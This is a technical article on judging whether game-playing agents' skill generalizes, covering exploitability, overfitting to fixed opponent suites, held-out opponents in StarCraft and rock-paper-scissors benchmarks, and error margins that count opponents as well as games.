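# Fixed Test Opponents, League Training and Exploitability: Judging Whether a Game-Playing Agent's Skill Generalizes

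## What a score against chosen opponents measures

Researchers usually evaluate a game-playing agent by having it play other players and counting the results. They use whatever opponents are convenient. Some are scripted, which means that a programmer wrote their behavior by hand, as with the computer players that ship with a video game. Others are frozen, which means that they learned by playing but their parameters no longer change. A fixed list of such opponents, used to score agents, is called an opponent suite.

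An agent may score highly against a suite of opponents because it is good at the game or because it has learned to exploit those opponents' particular mistakes. In the second case, its advantage can disappear against a new opponent. Distinguishing the two cases takes a little game theory, nearly all of which can be explained with rock-paper-scissors.

### Strategies, payoffs and equilibrium

A strategy specifies an action, or probabilities over the possible actions, for every situation a player can observe. In *Equilibrium Points in N-Person Games*, Nash (1950) used "mixed strategy" to mean a probability distribution over pure strategies, each of which is one definite plan.

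In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player wins the other loses. Write $u(\pi,\sigma)$ for the average payoff to an agent that plays strategy $\pi$ against an opponent that plays $\sigma$; the opponent then receives $-u(\pi,\sigma)$. A payoff matrix is a table of these averages for every pairing. For rock-paper-scissors, with one point for a win and the entries showing the row player's payoff, it looks like this:

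| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| Paper | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Scissors | −1 | +1 | 0 |

A best response to a strategy is a strategy that earns the most against it. Against a player who always chooses rock, the best response is to always choose paper. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy, so each strategy is a best response to the others. In the only equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, both players choose each move with probability one third.

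Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, presented equilibrium as a generalization of the existing solution for two-person zero-sum games. In those games, all equilibria give a player the same average payoff, as *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, 2007) notes in its summary of the theory. That payoff is the value of the game, $v$, and an equilibrium strategy earns at least $v$ on average against any opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, $v$ is zero.

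### The average, the worst score and exploitability

Suppose a suite $S$ contains $n$ opponents, $\sigma_1$ to $\sigma_n$. The average score of agent $\pi$ over the suite is

$$A_S(\pi)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}u(\pi,\sigma_i),$$

and its worst score within the suite is

$$W_S(\pi)=\min_{i}\,u(\pi,\sigma_i).$$

Exploitability replaces the suite with $\Sigma$, the set of all strategies that the rules allow, and measures the shortfall from the value of the game:

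$$E(\pi)=v-\min_{\sigma\in\Sigma}u(\pi,\sigma).$$

The opponent that achieves this minimum is a best response to $\pi$. Exploitability is never negative, and it is zero exactly when $\pi$ is an equilibrium strategy.

Every opponent in the suite also belongs to $\Sigma$, and a minimum over a larger set cannot be higher than a minimum over part of it. Hence

$$v-W_S(\pi)\le E(\pi).$$

The worst loss found within a suite never exceeds the true worst loss, and the two are equal only if the suite contains a best response to the agent. Adding new opponents can reduce the gap, but adding random mixtures of existing ones cannot, because the payoff against a mixture is a weighted average of the payoffs against its parts. A suite can therefore show that an agent is exploitable by at least some amount, but its scores alone cannot set an upper limit.

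The inequality holds for true averages, but measured scores are noisy, and the worst of many noisy scores tends to exaggerate the loss. For example, uniform random play has a true exploitability of zero, but Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023), in *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors*, measured a worst loss of about 9 points per 1,000 rounds when it played against their 43 bots.

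Many games give the two seats different roles, as poker does, and an agent then needs a strategy for each seat. Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011), in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, handle this by averaging what a best response wins from each:

$$E(\pi)=\frac{u_2(\pi_1,b_2(\pi_1))+u_1(b_1(\pi_2),\pi_2)}{2}.$$

Here $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ are the agent's strategies in the two seats, $b_2(\pi_1)$ and $b_1(\pi_2)$ are best responses to them, and $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the payoffs to each seat. The value $v$ cancels because a pair of games with the seats swapped has value zero, which is convenient in large games, where nobody knows $v$. The more general formula in *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (Li, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) reduces to the same quantity for two-player zero-sum games.

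Papers can report exploitability on different scales, so their scores may not be directly comparable. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports exploitability in fighting games as the win rate of the best response. On that scale, an unexploitable agent in a symmetric game without draws scores 50%, while the formulas above would give zero.

### Always rock against a biased bot

One of the bots that Lanctot and colleagues describe ignores its opponent and plays 20% rock, 20% paper and 60% scissors. Against it, "always rock" wins 60% of rounds, loses 20% and draws the rest:

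$$0.6\times(+1)+0.2\times(-1)+0.2\times 0=0.4.$$

The same sum gives −0.4 points a round for "always paper" and zero for "always scissors", so "always rock" is the best response. A learner that trains only against this bot and learns well should end up always playing rock.

If the suite contains only this bot, always rock's average and worst scores are both 0.4, so the results show no weakness. But always paper wins a full point from always rock every round, which gives always rock an exploitability of 1, the highest possible in this game. Uniform random play, the only unexploitable strategy, averages 0 against every opponent, including this bot, so the suite ranks it below always rock.

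Adding opponents to a suite helps only if one of them exploits the agent's weakness. A second bot that always plays scissors raises the always-rock agent's average score to 0.7 and leaves its worst score at 0.4. A third bot that always plays paper lowers the average to about 0.13 and the worst score to −1, which is the agent's true worst case.

Testing against an equilibrium opponent is a shortcut for this search, but breaking even with one does not limit how exploitable an agent can be. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) uses this test in two small poker games, Kuhn and Leduc, to check that an agent built to exploit weak players has kept its basic strength, and in Leduc the agent comes close to breaking even. The test catches some mistakes, since many poker errors lose chips even against an equilibrium player. But an equilibrium player does not adapt to exploit its opponent's weaknesses. In rock-paper-scissors,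 for example, always playing rock breaks even against uniform random play, which is the equilibrium strategy, even though it loses every round to an opponent who always plays paper.

The choice of opponents would matter much less if strength were a single scale. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, call a game transitive when each agent has a rating and the result of any pairing is the difference between the two ratings. In such a game, the agent that does best against one opponent does best against all of them, so any opponent will do as a test. Rock-paper-scissors is non-transitive, since rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper and paper beats rock. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, any symmetric two-player zero-sum game between parametrized agents is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. They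 also point out that, with a finite list of opponents, it is always possible that an agent that looks inferior belongs to a cycle whose other members have not yet been found. Somebody who has seen only rock and paper, for example, will conclude that rock is simply worse.

*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proves that Go contains a cycle of at least $2^{1000}$ strategies, each beating the one before it, with the first beating the last. The strategies in that proof are weak and rather artificial. The paper's broader hypothesis, checked on samples of strategies from nine games, is that cycles are largest at middling skill and shrink towards the top. If so, a suite of mediocre scripted bots draws its opponents from the skill range where beating one player is the weakest evidence that an agent can beat another.

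### Three claims that one table of results can prompt

A listed-opponent claim is that an agent does well against the opponents it was tested on. Supporting it requires only enough games against each opponent to keep the noise small. The claim can be true and useful, for instance to somebody who will only ever face those opponents.

A population claim is that an agent does well on average against new opponents from a stated source. If the source is a distribution $D$ over strategies, the claim is about the expected payoff $\mathbb{E}_{\sigma\sim D}[u(\pi,\sigma)]$. The suite average estimates this payoff only when the suite is a fair sample from $D$ and its members are held out, meaning they played no part in training the agent or in choosing it over its rivals. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023) scores StarCraft II agents against seven fixed opponents, including the game's built-in "very hard"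 bot, but it also uses that bot to tune settings and discard unpromising experiments. The bot is therefore not held out, even for an agent that never trained against it.

A worst-case claim is that no opponent can beat the agent by more than a stated amount. It needs an upper bound on exploitability, from a best-response calculation or a proof. Searching for a strong opponent and failing to find one gives only a lower bound, but a successful search can reveal a severe weakness. *VGC-Bench* (2025), a benchmark built on competitive Pokémon battles, trained exploiters, which are agents trained only to beat one target, against the highest-rated agent in each of four settings. All four exploiters reached a win rate of about 100%.

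*Automatically Reinforcing a Game AI* (St-Pierre, Hoock and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment in which a population claim held but the worst-case claim failed. A game program that makes random choices becomes deterministic if its random seed, the number that starts its random generator, is fixed. The researchers treated each seed as a separate player and picked the one with the best average record against a set of known seeds. Against the original program with fresh seeds, this player won 62% of games in Go, 71% in the Go variant Batoo, 54% in the board game Havannah and 53.5% in chess, so the improvement carried over to opponents not used in the selection. But when the researchers searched the unused seeds for the one that did best against this player, the seed they found beat it easily. All the opponents were also the same program with different random numbers, so the 62% does not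 predict results against other Go programs.

### Overfitting to an opponent

St-Pierre and colleagues also give an early definition of overfitting, a failure that suite scores can hide. In their sense, a program overfits when it performs poorly despite looking strong on a criterion used in its design. Their example is a designer who accepts every change that raises the success rate against program X and ends up with a program that is excellent against X but poor against Y. They treat exploitability as an indicator of overfitting, and because exploitability is hard to measure, they suggest using the worst performance against a set of opponents instead.

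High exploitability can indicate overfitting but doesn't define it, since an untrained agent can be very exploitable without having fitted anything. The chosen Go seed did well against fresh seeds and was still exploitable. Low exploitability is more informative because it rules out heavy losses to any new opponent, though an agent with low exploitability may still win very little from weak players, as uniform random play does. The direct sign of overfitting is that an agent does better against the opponents that shaped it than against comparable new ones.

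In poker, a program's score against one opponent can differ greatly from its scores against others. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling observed individual poker programs, typically for five million hands, built a statistical model of each, and computed an approximate best response to the model. One target was A60, a failed experimental program with glaring weaknesses. The response to A60 won 2,170 millibets per hand from it. A millibet is a thousandth of the smaller of the game's two fixed bet sizes, and a player who folds every hand loses 750 millibets per hand. The same response lost to all seven other programs in the test, by between 305 and 701 millibets per hand. A program close to equilibrium won only 93 millibets per hand from A60 but lost to none of the programs.

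Those figures also show how much an average depends on which opponents are included. Over all eight opponents, the response to A60 averages −142 and the near-equilibrium program +56. Over only A60 and PsOpti4, the averages are +864 and about +65, which reverses the order. Agents can win the most from very weak opponents, so those opponents dominate averages. *AlphaExploitem* shows the same pattern in Leduc poker, where the largest gains come from reckless scripted players and there is little to win from cautious ones.

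An agent's score can drop even when the new opponent was trained in much the same way as the old one. In *Robust Opponent Modeling via Adversarial Ensemble Reinforcement Learning in Asymmetric Imperfect-Information Games* (2019), agents trained against a single opponent model earned high rewards in training but low rewards against freshly trained opponents, even those that had learned with the same discount factor (the weight given to future rewards). *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (2017) reports that after very long training, agents in simulated physical contests did well against particular opponents but failed against others that differed only in the random seed of their training.

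### Why a fixed opponent is easy to overfit

When the other players are fixed, they become part of the environment. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, note that finding a best response then reduces to a single-agent learning problem, to which any reinforcement learning algorithm can be applied. A fixed opponent does not change its play when it is losing, but people do. In the human matches of *VGC-Bench*, the researchers heard that strong players could adapt to the agent and beat it after enough games in a row.

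A learner can also exploit a fixed opponent's repetition. St-Pierre and colleagues showed this with a learner that knew nothing about strategy and only chose its own program's random seed, favoring seeds that had won before. If the opponent's seed is also fixed, reusing a winning seed replays the same match and wins again. In all four games, the learner reached a 100% win rate against each deterministic opponent within about 128 matches, and it needed 32 when playing White in Go. A bot that randomizes its moves takes longer to learn, but if its probabilities never change, as with the 60% scissors player, a learner can still estimate them as accurately as it likes.

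Finally, games against any one opponent reach only some of the situations that can arise. A poker bot that never raises on the last round gives an agent no practice at facing such a raise, and a test against that bot will not show how the agent responds to one. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling met this problem when building their models. When the target program played against itself or near-equilibrium players, the games covered its decisions so unevenly that the researchers needed far more hands. They got better coverage by pairing it with a trivial player that called and raised at random.

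### Why researchers use fixed suites anyway

Researchers use fixed opponents mostly because more informative tests are harder to arrange. *AlphaStar Unplugged* places its seven opponents between checking the training loss, which is easy but uninformative, and playing a wide panel of humans including professionals, which is informative but hard to arrange. Built-in bots also often come with graded difficulty, such as the eight levels in Street Fighter that *Reinforcement Learning* mentions. An opponent that never changes lets a second laboratory repeat a test, or compare a new agent with one from another paper.

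Testing against an outside opponent can also reveal failures that training statistics miss. In *Territory Paint Wars*, Singh (2026) trained two agents against each other on a small grid game. Their win rates against each other stayed near 50%, which looks healthy, but one agent's win rate against a player making uniformly random moves fell from 73.5% to 21.6% over 4,000 episodes. Singh calls the outcome a Nash equilibrium between two narrow specialists, but it cannot be one in terms of wins and losses, because the game is symmetric and an equilibrium strategy would at least break even against a random player.

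This was one run of a small game, but a random player, about the simplest fixed opponent available, was enough to reveal a warning sign. To fix the weakness, Singh put the random player into 20% of training episodes, after which the win rate against it averaged 77.1% over ten runs. Because the random player was by then a training opponent, the recovered score supports a claim only about the listed opponents.

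Li and colleagues, who use language models to write game-playing search algorithms, try to keep scores comparable while limiting overfitting. They warn that static opponents encourage overfitting to a baseline's particular flaws, so they keep the opponent fixed only within a stage, where every candidate faces the same frozen one. When the candidates stop improving against it, the reigning champion plays a confirmation tournament, and its frozen copy becomes the next stage's opponent. They rank candidates only within a stage because scores against different champions are not on the same scale.

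## Choosing test opponents and holding some of them out

To support a population claim, a tester needs opponents that fairly represent a stated source and that had no influence on the agent. The tester therefore has to name the source, choose opponents that differ in playing style as well as strength, keep near-copies together when holding some opponents out for testing, and avoid using the held-out opponents in any decision about the agent. A series of StarCraft benchmarks shows that a high score can mean little without these steps.

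### A benchmark with one opponent

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) is a set of small battles in the video game StarCraft II. Each unit on one side is controlled by a separate learning agent with a limited view, and the game controls the enemy. A team's score is the share of battles it wins. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019) introduced the benchmark with 14 scenarios. The learning algorithm QMIX won over 95% of test battles in each of the five easy scenarios but made real progress in only two of the five hardest. By 2022, algorithms were winning nearly every battle in most scenarios, and in *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) examined how much skill those wins required.

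They trained agents whose only inputs were their own ID number and the current time step. Such an agent can't observe the battle, so it can only follow a timetable of actions. These agents did worse than normal ones overall. But with MAPPO, another common algorithm, they matched normal agents in at least four scenarios and won often in several more. They learned a good policy with at least one of the two algorithms in all but four scenarios. A timetable can win only if the battle unfolds in much the same way every time, and in SMAC the units, their starting places and the enemy's instructions never change.

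The enemy in SMAC was also simpler than StarCraft II's built-in AI on a "very difficult" setting, which is how SMAC's creators had described it. *SMAClite* (2023) reports that in three scenarios, with the random seed fixed and the agents acting at random, changing the difficulty setting left the rewards identical to at least ten decimal places. The researchers then removed the AI player from the game and concluded that it had never given the enemy units any orders. The units follow a single instruction in the map file to move towards a given point, usually where the agents start, and attack whatever they meet.

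*SMAC-Hard* (Deng, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes a flaw in that script. Enemy units that reach their destination without meeting anyone can get stuck there. Many trained teams learned to hide at the start, then pick off the stuck units one at a time.

Ellis and colleagues built SMACv2 so that agents could not win by following a fixed sequence of actions. It draws each side's units and starting positions at random for every battle, and agents that could not observe the battle failed in all of its scenarios. But the enemy is still the built-in AI. A good SMACv2 score is therefore evidence that a team can handle new starting situations, but little evidence of how it would fare against an enemy that fights differently.

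### Changing the enemy's script

Deng and colleagues replaced the enemy in a battle of ten marines against eleven with two scripts, one that attacks the nearest unit and another that attacks the weakest. QMIX and MAPPO each learned to win all or nearly all battles against either script alone within two million time steps. When the enemy chose between the scripts at random, QMIX won 36.88% of battles and MAPPO 39.38%. The two scripts call for opposite responses. A wounded marine should retreat if the enemy attacks the nearest unit, but step forward and draw fire if it attacks the weakest, so that the other marines can shoot.

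Those agents had trained against the mixture, so their low scores measure how hard it is to learn one policy for both scripts. To test generalization, the researchers wrote new scripts with the help of language models and tested agents against them after ten million steps of training on the original maps. They ran four algorithms on 23 maps. The win rate was zero in 60 of the 92 results, and on 12 maps no algorithm won at all.

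A zero could also mean that the new scripts are harder for everyone. The same paper gives results for agents that trained on the new scripts for ten million steps, which allows a check:

| QMIX win rate against the new scripts | Trained on the original script | Trained on the new scripts |
|---|---|---|
| 25 marines a side | 0% | 78% |
| Many banelings (suicide units) | 0% | 96% |
| Mixed force with medical support | 0% | 99% |
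| Two marines against one zealot | 0% | 0% |

In the first three rows, QMIX could learn to beat the new scripts, so their difficulty does not explain the zeros in the middle column. The last row does not show overfitting, because no agent learned to win there. Some of the drop may come from other changes to the game, since SMAC-Hard rebuilt the interface to let a second player give orders.

Some skills did carry over. In three scenarios, a team of three stalkers, which shoot from a distance, faces three, four or five zealots, which fight hand to hand. Teams trained with the QPLEX algorithm won 36%, 51% and 86% of these battles respectively against the new scripts, so they did best in the scenario that looks hardest. Deng and colleagues argue that a team can beat three zealots by simply attacking, but a team facing five has to learn to alternate between retreating and shooting, which works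 whichever stalker the zealots chase.

Kim, Byeon and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, ran a more systematic test in SMAX, a fast reimplementation of SMAC. They created 63 enemy scripts by varying how the enemy moves, picks targets and attacks, and combined each script with three starting distances. They trained on some of these configurations and held out others. The table shows win rates for MAPPO and for their own method, LEICA, averaged over five scenarios and eight training runs of each. LEICA rewards actions likely to influence the enemy's later behavior.

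| Configurations (trained on / held out) | MAPPO, trained on | MAPPO, held out | LEICA, trained on | LEICA, held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 / 3 | 75.7% | 66.5% | 94.9% | 89.4% |
| 10 / 5 | 53.7% | 19.7% | 76.1% | 55.1% |
| 30 / 10 | 53.5% | 17.2% | 63.5% | 33.9% |
| All three splits | 61.0% | 34.5% | 78.2% | 59.5% |

The gap is smallest with three training opponents, even though training against more opponents might be expected to shrink it. The composition of the sets may explain part of this. In the smallest split, two of the three held-out configurations differ from a training configuration in only one setting. In the largest, five of the 30 training configurations have enemies that never shoot, while all ten held-out configurations have enemies that do. This makes the training set easier, but not by enough to account for the gap. Even if MAPPO won every battle against those five,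 its average win rate against the other 25 would be about 44%, compared with 17.2% against the held-out ten.

Opponents can also differ in important ways even when they share most settings. In the largest split, seven of the ten held-out configurations differ from a training configuration in only one setting, and MAPPO still did badly. Deng and colleagues' two marine scripts differed only in which unit they attacked, and this reversed the right response.

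### Losing to a weaker opponent

In most games it is hard to be sure that a new opponent is not simply stronger. Raghu, Irpan and colleagues (2018), in *Can Deep Reinforcement Learning Solve Erdos-Selfridge-Spencer Games?*, an early study of this problem, used a game with a known perfect strategy. An attacker has pieces on a ladder with levels from 0 to $K$. Each turn the attacker divides the pieces into two groups, the defender destroys one group, and the pieces in the other move up a level. The attacker wins if a piece reaches the top. With $n_i$ pieces on level $i$, the potential of a position is

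$$\phi=\sum_{i=0}^{K}n_i\,2^{-(K-i)}.$$

If $\phi$ starts below 1, the defender can always win by destroying the group with the higher potential. The surviving group has at most half of the total potential, and moving up a level doubles its potential, so the total never rises. A piece at the top would have a potential of 1 by itself, so no piece can reach the top.

The researchers trained defenders against an optimal attacker from positions with a potential of 0.95, then tested them against an attacker that deliberately makes uneven groups and is in theory easier to beat. The defenders' performance dropped sharply, although the same simple rule wins against both attackers.

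This may be because the optimal attacker makes the groups as equal as it can. If each has a potential of 0.475, the remaining group doubles to 0.95 whichever one the defender destroys, so the choice does not matter and the defender learns little from it. An uneven attacker might offer groups of 0.19 and 0.76. If the defender destroys the smaller one, the other doubles to 1.52, and a good attacker can then force a win. Some trained defenders even destroyed an empty group instead of one with a piece in it.

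Defenders trained against an attacker that was learning too did noticeably better against the uneven attacker, which they had never faced. Training or testing only against the strongest available opponent can therefore miss serious weaknesses, because a strong opponent may never create the situations where the agent fails.

### The 43 rock-paper-scissors bots

Lanctot and colleagues provide the cleanest measurement of how much an agent loses against new opponents. Their game is 1,000 rounds of rock-paper-scissors, and an agent's return is the rounds it wins minus the rounds it loses. The opponents are 43 bots from two programming contests in the early 2000s. Contestants wrote 25 of them, and the other 18 are mostly simple bots included to give the contestants something to exploit.

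Agents receive two scores against these 43 bots. Population return is the agent's average return against a bot drawn at random, which is the suite average $A_S$. Within-population exploitability is the average amount by which the most damaging bot beats the agent, which is the worst score $W_S$ with its sign reversed.

| Agent | Contact with the 43 bots | Population return | Within-population exploitability |
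|---|---|---|---|
| Greenberg, winner of the second contest | Is one of them | 288.2 | 3.6 |
| PopRL | Trained against all of them | 258.0 | 11.0 |
| 70-billion-parameter language model | No training on the game | 201.0 | 45.8 |
| Uniform random play | None | 0.0 | 9.3 |
| R-NaD, an equilibrium-seeking learner | Trained against itself | −10 to −5 | 20 to 40 |

PopRL trains two copies of an agent, each of which sometimes plays the other and otherwise plays a randomly chosen bot. Playing the bots trains the agent to exploit mistakes, and playing the other copy discourages it from becoming predictable. The agent also learns to guess which opponent it is facing. It has the highest population return of any learner in the study, but it trained against every bot in the test, so its scores support only a claim about the listed opponents.

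R-NaD shows the opposite weakness. It learned to play almost at random, which makes it hard to exploit, and it won nothing from bots that always play rock or always copy the last move. (The paper's summary table gives its return as −10 to 5, but the range in the text, −10 to −5, fits the other figures.)

Small differences in the last column are mostly noise, since random play scores 9.3 there and the contest bot that also plays at random scores 1.2.

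The language model, from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, received the history of moves as text, predicted the opponent's next move and played the move that beats it. It lost to 15 of the bots, mostly by small amounts, and won more than 840 points from each of six others. Those six account for two thirds of its population return, so the same model would have scored much lower in a contest with fewer very weak bots.

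### What happened with ten bots held out

Lanctot and colleagues measured generalization with IMPALA, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, using a version with a memory of the match so far. When it was trained and tested against all 43 bots, its population return reached about 220. They then trained it against 33 bots and tested it against the other ten, repeating this for 50 different splits. The average return against the left-out bots was 120 to 130.

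So the learner kept a little over half of its winnings, which shows real skill. The same algorithm, trained against a copy of itself, earned at most about 16 from the bots. Repeating the split also deals with the problem of unmatched sets in the SMAX results. Each bot was left out about 12 times on average, so the left-out bots, taken together, were about as hard to beat as the full 43.

Some of the drop from 220 may come from having fewer training opponents, because the learner that scored 220 trained on all 43 bots, while the learners in the split runs trained on only 33. The paper does not give their returns against those 33. The held-out bots also came from the same two contests as the training bots, so the result of 120 to 130 applies to new entries in those contests and may not carry over to other opponents, such as human players.

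In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a neural network on games among 30 bots to predict each bot's next move, then tested it on games involving the other 13. It was right 69% of the time when both players were familiar. Accuracy fell to 67% when only the predicted bot's opponent was new, and to 58% when only the predicted bot was new. With both new it was 56%, still far above the 33% that guessing would give. The network had more trouble with unfamiliar strategies than with the unfamiliar situations that a new opponent creates.

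Training IMPALA to also identify its opponent raised its return against left-out bots by 11 to 16 points. ContRM, which never trained against any of the bots, did better still. It keeps track of several simple rules, such as "play what beats the opponent's last move", and favors those that would have done well so far in the match. It scored 164.8 against the bots, with a within-population exploitability of 16.3. This suggests that adapting during a match can help more against new opponents than training against other opponents beforehand, at least when a match lasts 1,000 rounds.

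### How much of the worst case the bots revealed

Lanctot and colleagues also checked how much the worst score within the suite might understate true exploitability, using the bots themselves as targets. They trained eight learners against each bot for millions of games, four using IMPALA and four using a simpler method called Q-learning, and recorded the largest win. Averaged over the 43 bots, the best learner won 420.3 points and the most damaging fellow bot won 316.1, or 75.2% as much. For most individual bots, this percentage was between 50% and 100%.

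Testing a bot against the other 42 revealed about three quarters of the weakness found by training that took much more computation. The researchers judged this good enough to use the 42-bot test for the rest of the study. The figure is probably optimistic, for two reasons. The trained learners may also have missed weaknesses, in which case the true share is lower. The ratio also describes hand-written bots, many of which are easy to exploit in ways that another bot already tries. PopRL trained to avoid losing to exactly these 43 bots, so its weakness could be much larger than its score of 11.0, and only an exploiter trained against PopRL would find it.

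### Naming a source and choosing for variety

The wording of a population claim depends on where the opponents came from. Results against contest entries support a claim about contest entries. Researchers can also draw scripts from a family with adjustable settings, as Kim and colleagues did, or train opponents and freeze them. *SLICR* (2026) extends SMAC-Hard by adding frozen copies of trained enemy teams alongside the scripting tools. An agent that beats such teams may do well against other teams trained the same way but still lose to a human with an unusual plan.

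Drawing opponents at random from a source gives the fairest average, but a small draw can miss whole styles of play. Dividing the source into types and drawing from each avoids this. *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this in Kuhn poker, a three-card game small enough to map the second player's strategies. It divides the map into six regions and draws one held-out opponent at random from each. If some types are more common than others, the tester should weight each type's results by its share of the source. Otherwise, the average describes a different population.

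Trained opponents tend to be similar unless training encourages them to differ. The same paper trains them one after another and rewards each for choosing actions unlike the average of those before it. This produces different behavior, but opponents can behave differently without testing different skills. Comparing their results in the payoff matrix is a more direct check. If two opponents get nearly the same results against every agent, the second adds almost nothing to the test.

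Opponents held out of training may not be new to a language model. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (Hennes, Li and colleagues, 2026) used the 43 bots as an outside test for strategies that a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had written as computer programs. The system never trained against the bots, and its best version by combined score had a population return of 159.8 and a within-population exploitability of 37.7. A neural network trained by a comparable procedure lost 108.9 points on average and 423.2 to the opponent that beat it most heavily. But code for the bots has been public for two decades, so Gemini may have read some of it.

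### Splitting by author, training run and shared code

A test on held-out opponents is too easy if near-copies of them remain among the other opponents. The rock-paper-scissors bots appear to include several pairs of near-copies. Markov5 and MarkovBails both have population returns of 111.19, SweetRock and Piedra have 146.3 and 146.1, and Marble and Granite have 148.7 and 149.3. The exploitabilities within each pair are also close, and according to the paper, a few contestants submitted two entries.

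When 43 bots are split at random into 33 for training and ten for testing, a held-out bot's near-copy has a 33 in 42 chance, or 79%, of being in the training set. The learner has then practised against a bot very similar to one it is tested on, so the 120 to 130 points that IMPALA earned from held-out bots are probably more than it would earn from bots unlike any of the 33 it trained on.

The remedy is to put each group of related opponents entirely in training or entirely in the held-out set. For hand-written bots, the natural group is everything by one author, but that is not always enough because authors borrow from each other. Greenberg's author extended another author's bot, IocaineBot, which won the first contest, so the two belong in one group. AntiFlatBot exists only to exploit FlatBot3, so an agent that has trained against one may have learned something about the other.

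Trained opponents from the same training run belong in the same group. Successive frozen copies from one run share most of their habits, so holding out every fifth copy tests little more than whether the agent can interpolate. Runs that start from the same pretrained network, or that trained against each other, should also stay together. DeepMind kept a separate set of validation agents when it developed AlphaStar, its StarCraft II player, and researchers who study cooperative games hold out partners for the same reason.

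When scripts have adjustable settings, a tester can hold out every script that uses a particular value of one setting. Kim and colleagues required only that no exact configuration appear in both training and testing. A stricter tester would train the agent against enemies that attack the nearest unit or a random one, and reserve all enemies that attack the weakest unit for testing.

### Keeping the test opponents out of selection

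An opponent can influence an agent without appearing in training. If a researcher trains 20 agents and reports the one that does best against the test suite, the suite has been used to select that agent, and the agent's score on it will tend to be too high. Using the suite to decide when to stop training, which settings to use or which version of a method to publish has the same effect.

The 43-bot study has some of this problem. It reports the best performance that each baseline run achieved against the bots. IMPALA's settings came from a search in which it played all 43 bots, including those later used as left-out bots. ContRM's 164.8 comes from the best of 16 versions, judged by a combined score against the bots. The effect on ContRM's result is probably small, since the three closest variants earned about 157 each. But none of these agents played against strictly held-out bots.

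Researchers can divide the opponents into three groups. They train the agent against the first, compare versions of it using the second, and leave the third unused until only one agent is left to test. If there are few opponents, they can repeat the process over many splits, provided they choose the settings afresh within each split.

*Beyond Static Evaluation* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026) came close to this in a simulated game of capture the flag between teams of three boats. Language models repeatedly rewrote a strategy's code, and the system kept the versions that scored well against five opponents. The researchers used five other opponents only to log progress and test the result. They reported every method's scores after 400 rounds of rewriting, so nobody could pick the round with the best held-out scores.

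ShinkaEvolve, an existing system, won 78.0% of games against the five familiar opponents and 34.2% against the held-out five. FAMOU, the researchers' own system, adds each new champion to the pool of opponents that later versions must beat. It won about 74% against the familiar five and 61.7% against the held-out five. Both systems faced the same ten opponents, so a difference in difficulty between the two groups cannot explain why FAMOU's win rate fell much less. But FAMOU used more computing time, because it also replayed promising candidates over more games.

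The extra games matter because, in early trials, scores from three games per opponent barely correlated with scores from 20 to 40 games (rank correlation 0.11). A system that selects candidates on three games therefore mostly picks lucky ones, as does a researcher who selects on a few test games.

### Counting opponents as well as games

Suppose an agent plays 200 games against each of five opponents and wins 80% overall. Its win rates against the individual opponents have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. The usual calculation treats the 1,000 games as independent and gives a 95% margin of

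$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times 0.2}{1000}}\approx 0.025,$$

or about 2.5 points. That margin answers a narrow question, namely how much the result would change if the agent played the same five opponents again.

A population claim is about opponents that the agent has not met. For that, the sample consists of five win rates, and the margin comes from the spread between them. With five values, the right multiplier is 2.78, from the t distribution with 4 degrees of freedom:

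$$2.78\times\frac{15}{\sqrt{5}}\approx 19\text{ points}.$$

The agent's average against the source could plausibly be anywhere from 61% to 99%. Playing more games against the same five would barely help, because nearly all of the spread comes from real differences between opponents. Spreading the same 1,000 games over more opponents helps a great deal:

| Opponents | Games against each | Margin for a population claim |
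|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | about 19 points |
| 20 | 50 | about 7 points |
| 100 | 10 | about 4 points |

These figures assume that the opponents are independent draws. Five frozen copies from one training run are closer to one opponent than to five.

Published error margins often leave out the uncertainty that comes from the choice of held-out opponents. Kim and colleagues report a held-out win rate of 34.5% for MAPPO, with a standard error of 3.0 points calculated over 120 training runs. All the runs on a given split faced the same held-out enemies, so the standard error reflects only luck in training and differences between scenarios. A different choice of enemies could change the win rate by more than 3.0 points.

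The choice of test opponents can have a large effect on an agent's average return. The language model's returns against the 43 bots have a standard deviation of about 330 points. If the bots were a random sample of possible entries, the estimate of its average return against all possible entries would be 201 points, with a margin of error of about 100.

Comparisons between agents can be much more precise than the agents' individual averages, because a bot that is easy for one agent is usually easy for another. The smallest Chinchilla model in the study had a population return of 110.1, which is 90.9 less than the largest. Taking the difference bot by bot cancels most of the variation and leaves a margin of error of about 31 points. The evidence that the large model is better is therefore strong, even though its average is uncertain.

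Neither margin in the five-opponent example supports a population claim if the tester picked the opponents by hand. The 2.5-point margin applies only to those five opponents, and the 19-point margin depends on random sampling. A tester who picks bots that come with the game or are easy to install cannot calculate how far they differ from the rest. Adding more bots of the same kind shrinks the margin but not that difference. SMAC is the extreme case because it has a single enemy script, so the tester cannot measure the spread between opponents, however many battles the agents fight. A tester with hand-picked opponents can still report the result against each one and make a listed-opponent claim.

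## Ranking agents from a table of results

Playing several agents against each other produces a payoff matrix, which testers usually want to turn into a ranking. To do so, they must decide how much each opponent counts. The most common methods count every entrant equally, so an agent can rise or fall depending on who else entered, even if it plays the same way.

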